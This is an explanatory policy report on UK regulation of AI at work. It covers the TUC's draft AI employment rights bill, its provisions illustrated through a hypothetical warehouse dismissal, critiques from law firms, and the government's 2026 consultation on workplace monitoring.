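In its 2024 response, the UK government relied mainly on existing law. It acknowledged that AI could increase surveillance at work and discrimination in recruitment, but said that Britain's employment protections and specialist tribunals gave workers "a strong foundation". It promised new guidance on AI in recruitment, but did not show that workers were successfully using these protections against algorithms.

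The TUC relied on the legal analysis it had commissioned in 2021, which had found useful protections as well as serious gaps. At the April conference, Robin Allen, who co-wrote the analysis, went beyond its findings when he warned that without more money, expertise and control of AI, "the whole idea of any rights at work will become illusory". The TUC also cited an Amsterdam appeal court ruling in favour of drivers who had used European data protection law to challenge "robo-firing". The ruling supports both sides of the dispute, because the drivers won under rules that Britain then shared. It showed that the existing law could work, which was also a good reason not to weaken it.

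The consultation gave the TUC some independent support. Of the 409 written responses, most of those that addressed redress for harm from AI said existing routes were inadequate, because such harm is hard to detect and litigation is expensive. The TUC makes much the same argument about AI at work. However, over half of respondents thought the five principles would cover the main risks if regulators implemented them effectively. Respondents were not a representative sample, and they were discussing AI in general.

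### From the 2024 response to the present

The government published its response on 6 February 2024. It kept the principles voluntary but made concessions on the regulators. It offered them £10 million to develop their skills and tools, on the same day that it announced £80 million for AI research centres, and asked a number of regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April. It also promised to review the regulators' powers for gaps, as Clark had urged. Three months earlier, Mian had told MPs that there was no evidence of such gaps.

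Ministers now accepted that every country would eventually need legislation on AI, "once understanding of risk has matured". They had in mind binding rules for the few companies developing the most capable general-purpose models, not for employers who used AI. Paul Nowak, the TUC's general secretary, responded the same day in the TUC's *Government is still “ducking the issue” of regulating AI at work*. He called for a law specific to employment, which he said would give certainty to businesses as well as workers. This was shrewd because the government had justified the white paper partly by citing businesses' complaints that the existing rules were unclear.

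The data protection bill lapsed when Sunak called a general election before Parliament had passed it. Labour won the election in July 2024 and revived much of the bill in the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025. The Act follows the Conservative plan closely on automated decisions. Since February 2026, an employer has generally been able to leave a significant decision to software without showing that this is necessary for a contract, as long as it provides the safeguards. Tighter limits remain for specially protected data, such as information about health and trade union membership. A fully automated dismissal based on medical records would therefore still be hard to justify.

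The TUC had also objected to the Conservatives' plans to weaken impact assessments and to let employers refuse "vexatious" requests for data, and Labour left both out of its new Act. The TUC had warned that the Conservatives' bill might lead the EU to restrict the flow of personal data to Britain, but the European Commission renewed its approval of British data protection in December 2025, after Labour's Act had passed.

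Labour had promised in its manifesto binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech of July 2024 repeated the aim more cautiously. The government had not introduced a bill to do this by the end of 2025. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, had proposed a broader law in November 2023 that would have created an AI authority. The House of Lords passed his bill, but it lapsed at the election, and he introduced it again in March 2025 without government backing.

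## The TUC's draft law on AI at work and what became of it

While ministers were deciding whether Britain needed an AI law, the TUC drafted one for the workplace. It published the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill on 18 April 2024, exactly a year after its London conference on AI at work. The draft has 52 sections and is written as a complete bill, with a blank for the name of the MP who would present it.

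### How the bill was made

The Labour MP Mick Whitley had already asked the Commons, on 17 May 2023, for leave to introduce a bill that drew on the TUC's 2021 manifesto, including its proposed duty to consult workers, right to human review and reversed burden of proof. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers’ Rights)* (2023), MPs agreed without a vote, but Whitley told them he was "realistic about its chances of becoming law" and hoped at least to start a conversation. Computer Weekly's *TUC publishes legislative proposal to protect workers from AI* reported that the bill went no further after the parliamentary session ended in October, before the second reading planned for November.

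The TUC launched its own taskforce on 4 September 2023. Robin Allen and Dee Masters, who had written the 2021 legal analysis, drafted the bill with colleagues. Bell co-chaired the advisory committee with Gina Neff, executive director of the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge. The centre ran the secretariat. At the launch, Neff said that AI safety "isn't just a challenge for the future". The open letter made the same argument against the Bletchley agenda eight weeks later.

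The committee met three times between September 2023 and February 2024, according to the TUC's *The AI Bill project*. Members received the latest draft before each meeting, and the lawyers revised it afterwards. The members came from five unions, several universities and research institutes, techUK, the British Computer Society and the CIPD, the professional body for personnel managers. HRreview also named four MPs: David Davis (Conservative), Darren Jones and Whitley (Labour), and Chris Stephens (Scottish National Party).

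The TUC said that the bill expressed its own policy, and not that of the members' organisations unless they said so. Some supported it publicly. In the TUC's press release, *UK is “losing race against time” to regulate AI in the workplace*, Anna Thomas of the Institute for the Future of Work, Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data and a fellow of the British Computer Society praised the bill. The release has no such statement from techUK or the CIPD, whose support would have counted for more because their members would have had to comply.

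### Which decisions the bill would cover

Most of the bill applies only when an employer uses AI for high-risk decision-making. The 2021 manifesto had left the meaning of "high-risk" largely to guidance, but the bill defines a high-risk decision as one that an AI system takes or supports and that could have legal or similarly significant effects on a worker, employee or jobseeker.

Allen and Masters adapted this test from Article 22 of the UK GDPR, but did not limit it to decisions made by software alone. The bill would therefore apply when a manager dismisses someone on a program's recommendation, a common arrangement that Article 22 mostly does not cover.

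A schedule to the bill lists activities that count as high-risk unless the employer proves otherwise. They include recruitment, pay, working hours, performance assessment, discipline and dismissal. The TUC's explanatory notes exclude routine, low-impact automation, such as filtering data in a spreadsheet. The bill uses the OECD's definition of AI, under which a system infers from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions. A program that just counts sick days might therefore fall outside the bill, as it probably fell outside the white paper.

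### What employers would have to do

Before using AI for high-risk decisions, an employer would have to complete a Workplace AI Risk Assessment. The assessment would describe the system, its data and the logic behind its decisions, and assess the risks to workers' rights under health and safety, equality, human rights and data protection law. The employer would repeat it at least once a year. Later assessments would also have to cover inaccurate decisions, effects on groups protected by equality law, and how often a human had changed the result.

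The employer would have to share the assessment with staff and discuss their concerns at least a month before the first decision. It would also have to consult the recognised union, or other employee representatives if there was none, "with a view to reaching agreement". The drafters modelled this duty on collective redundancy law, which makes employers consult but gives unions no veto. Employers would also keep a register of their high-risk systems that workers and jobseekers could read.

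Anyone harmed by a high-risk decision could ask for a personal written explanation and for a human to reconsider the decision. The employer would have 28 days to respond to each request. The person reconsidering the decision would need suitable training and the power to change it. Employers could refuse "vexatious or excessive" requests, although the TUC had objected to a similar test in the Conservatives' data protection bill. Under the TUC's version, however, the employer would have to prove that a request was vexatious.

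A more serious weakness is an exception for cases where an explanation is not "reasonably practicable". The draft law applies it, in the same words, to both the right to an explanation and the right to human reconsideration. Read literally, this would let an employer refuse both if its system was too opaque to explain. The repetition looks like a drafting mistake, because workers most need human reconsideration in such cases.

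The bill would prohibit high-risk decisions that use emotion recognition to a worker's detriment. It defines emotion recognition as AI that infers attention, emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as facial images. This prohibition is narrower than the outright ban described in the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Draft law calls for protections at work when employers use AI* (2024). A haulage company could still use a camera that warned tired drivers to take a break, as long as it did not use the readings against them.

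In discrimination cases, the employer would have to prove that its AI had not broken equality law. At present a claimant must first establish facts that point to discrimination. The bill would also extend the Equality Act to how employers advertise to jobseekers, which would help the woman in the lawyers' 2021 example who never saw the job advertisement. In return, employers would get a new defence if they had bought the system, left it unmodified, audited it for discrimination and put safeguards in place.

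Unions could demand the data about their members that an employer used for AI decisions, normally anonymised. Employees would also have a right to disconnect, meaning employers could not require them to answer messages outside working hours except in an emergency or under a collective or workforce agreement. The TUC justified this as a protection against AI making work more intense, but the right would apply equally in workplaces without AI.

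The bill would let ministers exempt firms with fewer than ten employees from some of the duties. AI providers could test new systems in a "sandbox", a supervised trial during which specified parts of the law would not apply. Regulators would have to apply the white paper's five principles, which ministers had left voluntary, and a sixth on equality. Most of the bill would take effect two years after Parliament passed it, to give employers and unions time to prepare.

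### A dismissal in a warehouse

Suppose a warehouse company buys software with a model that scores each packer weekly from scanner data and recommends dismissing those who score lowest. One of the lowest scorers has worked there for four months and has a disability that slows her down late in long shifts. A manager reads the recommendation and dismisses her.

Under current law, before the company turns the software on, it must tell packers how it uses their data and assess the risks of intrusive monitoring, but it need not show them the assessment. Under the TUC bill, the company could not use the scores to dismiss anyone until it had shared its risk assessment and consulted the packers and their representatives. Someone might then point out that the model counts a slow hour at the end of a shift as poor effort.

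After the dismissal, data protection law lets her ask for information about the decision, contest it and request human intervention if the manager merely approved the recommendation, because the decision was then in effect fully automated. Those safeguards do not apply if the manager considered her case properly. Under the bill, she could ask for an explanation and a human reconsideration in both cases, because the software supported the decision.

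She cannot bring an ordinary claim for unfair dismissal, because that requires two years' service, falling to six months in January 2027. The bill would let her claim from her first day if the main reason for her dismissal was "unfair reliance" on high-risk decision-making. The company would have to prove that its reliance on the score was fair, and the tribunal would check whether the company had carried out its assessment and consultation. If her case looked strong, she could ask the tribunal for interim relief, which can keep her paid until the hearing.

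She can already claim disability discrimination without a minimum period of service, but she must first produce evidence that points to it, and most of that evidence is inside the company's software. The bill would make the company prove that the score did not discriminate. But the company could still win by showing that it had audited the software thoroughly, even if the score had disadvantaged her. This defence makes the bill more favourable to careful employers than a summary of its new rights suggests. If the defence succeeded, she would have to pursue the supplier under whatever other part of the Equality Act applied.

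The company could also defend the dismissal. If it had consulted its staff, checked the score and made allowances for her disability, a tribunal might well find the dismissal fair. If she were legally a casual "worker" rather than an employee, she would have the rights to an explanation and reconsideration but could not bring the new dismissal claim. Many people in warehouses and delivery companies lack employee status.

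### The poll and the objections

The TUC published the bill with a YouGov poll of 2,324 adults, carried out online on 4 and 5 April 2024. Only the 1,451 who were in work answered these questions:

| Opinion | Share of working adults |
|---|---|
| Employers should have to consult staff before introducing technologies such as AI | 69% |
| Oppose AI in decisions on performance management and bonuses | 71% |
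| Oppose AI making hiring decisions | 77% |
| Oppose AI making firing decisions | 86% |

These majorities are far too large to be due to sampling error. But YouGov weighted the answers to represent all adults, not just workers, and it did not mention the cost of new rules or ask about the bill. The bill would let employers use AI in all these decisions if they met its conditions, so many of the 86 per cent might have thought it too lenient.

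Lawyers' main reservation was the bill's breadth. The law firm CMS said in *Is the UK's pro-innovation approach to AI regulation sustainable?* that "high-risk" was broadly defined and that a wide range of activities were presumed to fall within it. The drafters answer that an employer can rebut the presumption and that ministers could issue guidance on how to do so. This only partly addresses the objection, because the schedule ends with acts or omissions "consequential to employment", which could describe almost anything a manager does. The employer would have to prove that each harmless use was harmless. In 2021 the TUC had wanted a definition that excluded harmless uses.

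Another law firm, Linklaters, thought the register and risk assessments would impose "tight controls" on employers, but was otherwise fairly favourable, calling the bill a ready-made framework for future legislation. It also noted that the penalties were much lighter than under the EU's AI Act, where a company that uses banned emotion recognition can be fined up to 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Under the TUC bill, the company would owe compensation to the workers concerned, up to a maximum that the draft leaves blank.

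The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy responded to the objection about cost by saying that the audit defence, the sandboxes and the exemption for very small companies would leave room for innovation. But ministers would not have to grant the exemption, and a firm with ten employees would not qualify for it. A firm that size would have to write a yearly risk assessment and hold two kinds of consultation to use a tool that ranks CVs. The TUC published no estimate of what this would cost, so the objection has not been properly answered.

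The bill also overlaps with data protection law, which already requires an impact assessment for intrusive monitoring, with much of the same content as the bill's. The TUC still answers, as it did in 2021, that existing law helps but leaves gaps, and the warehouse example supports this. Guidance could let employers combine the two assessments, since the bill leaves the form of the new one to ministers.

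### What has happened to the TUC's demands

Parliament had enacted none of the bill by December 2026, although people who wanted legislation referred to it. In July 2025 the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones cited its provisions on risk assessments and the right to human review during a Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Employment Rights Bill* (2025). But the Employment Rights Act 2025 created no general duty to consult staff about new technology.

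In August 2025 the TUC called for a "pro-worker AI innovation strategy" that covered jobs and skills as well as management by software. According to FM Business Daily, it wanted workplace protections to start with its model bill, along with better social security and retraining for people whose jobs AI disrupted. Bell told The Independent that workers could gain from the technology, but that the alternative was "bleak", with jobs degraded or displaced while shareholders grew richer. A poll published with the strategy found that half the public worried about AI's effect on their jobs.

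The bill would do little to address that worry. It would regulate employers' use of AI to decide whom to dismiss, but a company could still close a department because AI could do the work, as long as managers made that decision without using AI.

In early 2026 the TUC told union members that AI might be slowing recruitment in fields such as programming, but that there was not yet evidence of widespread job losses. In July it accepted that AI might create new kinds of work, as earlier technologies had, but argued that the people who lost out would still need help.

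Ministers have done more about jobs than about rights. In January 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced an AI and the Future of Work Unit to monitor the labour market and advise when new policies were needed, according to IFOW's *DSIT Announcement* (2026). The government also backed an Early Careers Alliance, which will study how entry-level work is changing, and AI bootcamps for young people at risk of unemployment. In the Morning Star, Bell called the government's moves "tentative first steps towards a pro-worker AI agenda", while the TUC urged ministers to legislate for workers' rights as well. Bell was right to call them tentative, because none of these measures gives a worker a claim against an employer. Still, the general secretary of the union Prospect co-chairs the alliance, whereas no union had a place at Bletchley.

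On 8 June 2026 John McDonnell, one of the MPs who presented Whitley's bill in 2023, told a meeting about AI and journalism that campaigners were "not getting very far in terms of firm legislative commitments", according to The Freelance's *ʻNo means no’* (2026). He suggested they build on the TUC's proposals.

### The consultation on monitoring at work

The nearest the government has come to the bill is a consultation on workplace monitoring technologies, which ran from 8 July to 30 September 2026. Labour had promised in its Plan to Make Work Pay that, "at a minimum", employers would have to consult and negotiate with unions or elected staff representatives before introducing surveillance technology. In the UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), ministers instead asked whether to intervene at all, and offered three options:

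- a statutory code of practice, which tribunals could take into account;
- a legal duty to consult and negotiate, which would need a new Act of Parliament;
- guidance with no legal force.

Ministers stated no preference and added that "no intervention remains a legitimate outcome". This was a clear retreat from the "at a minimum" promise, which only the second option would keep.

The code would do little for the packer in the warehouse. If she won a discrimination claim and the company had unreasonably ignored the code, a tribunal could raise her compensation by up to 25 per cent. If she had no other claim, she would get nothing for the breach. A duty to consult could help her earlier by exposing the flaw in the score, but the company could go ahead without the union's agreement. None of the options includes the TUC's reversed burden of proof or its new dismissal claim.

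Unlike the TUC bill, the consultation covers monitoring software whether or not it uses AI. The sick-day counter, which the bill might not cover, would probably count as a monitoring technology in the consultation.

The UK government also set out the case against a legal duty in more detail than the bill's earlier critics had. It argued that companies often introduce monitoring through pilots and updates, so it may be hard to say when they must consult. Small firms may lack the staff to consult properly, and delay could put some off useful technology when ministers want Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country. The first point is the strongest, and it also applies to the TUC bill. The bill requires consultation before high-risk decisions start and every year after that, but does not say clearly what happens when a supplier changes the software in between.

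It is also unclear how common monitoring is. The government cited a 2025 survey of managers in which one in three organisations monitored employees' digital activity, up from one in five employers in 2023 research, but other estimates range from 20 to 85 per cent. Ministers can reasonably ask for better figures, but they do not need them to keep a promise about consultation, which would cost little if few employers used the technology.

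The TUC responded on 28 September with *Make Work Pay*, in which Cantwell-Corn, who now leads its policy on AI, and his colleague Isabella Rhodes welcomed the consultation and quoted Labour's promise back to ministers. They argued that employers who impose monitoring without negotiation lose their workers' trust and expertise, and so use the technology less well. The government had listed much the same benefits for a duty to consult. Their survey evidence was weaker. In a 2020 poll of 7,500 Prospect members, more than 70 per cent had no confidence in how employers involved them in decisions about technology, but the poll was six years old and covered only one union.

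Ministers had not yet chosen between the options when Hodge (2026) returned to the subject on 3 December in *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools*.
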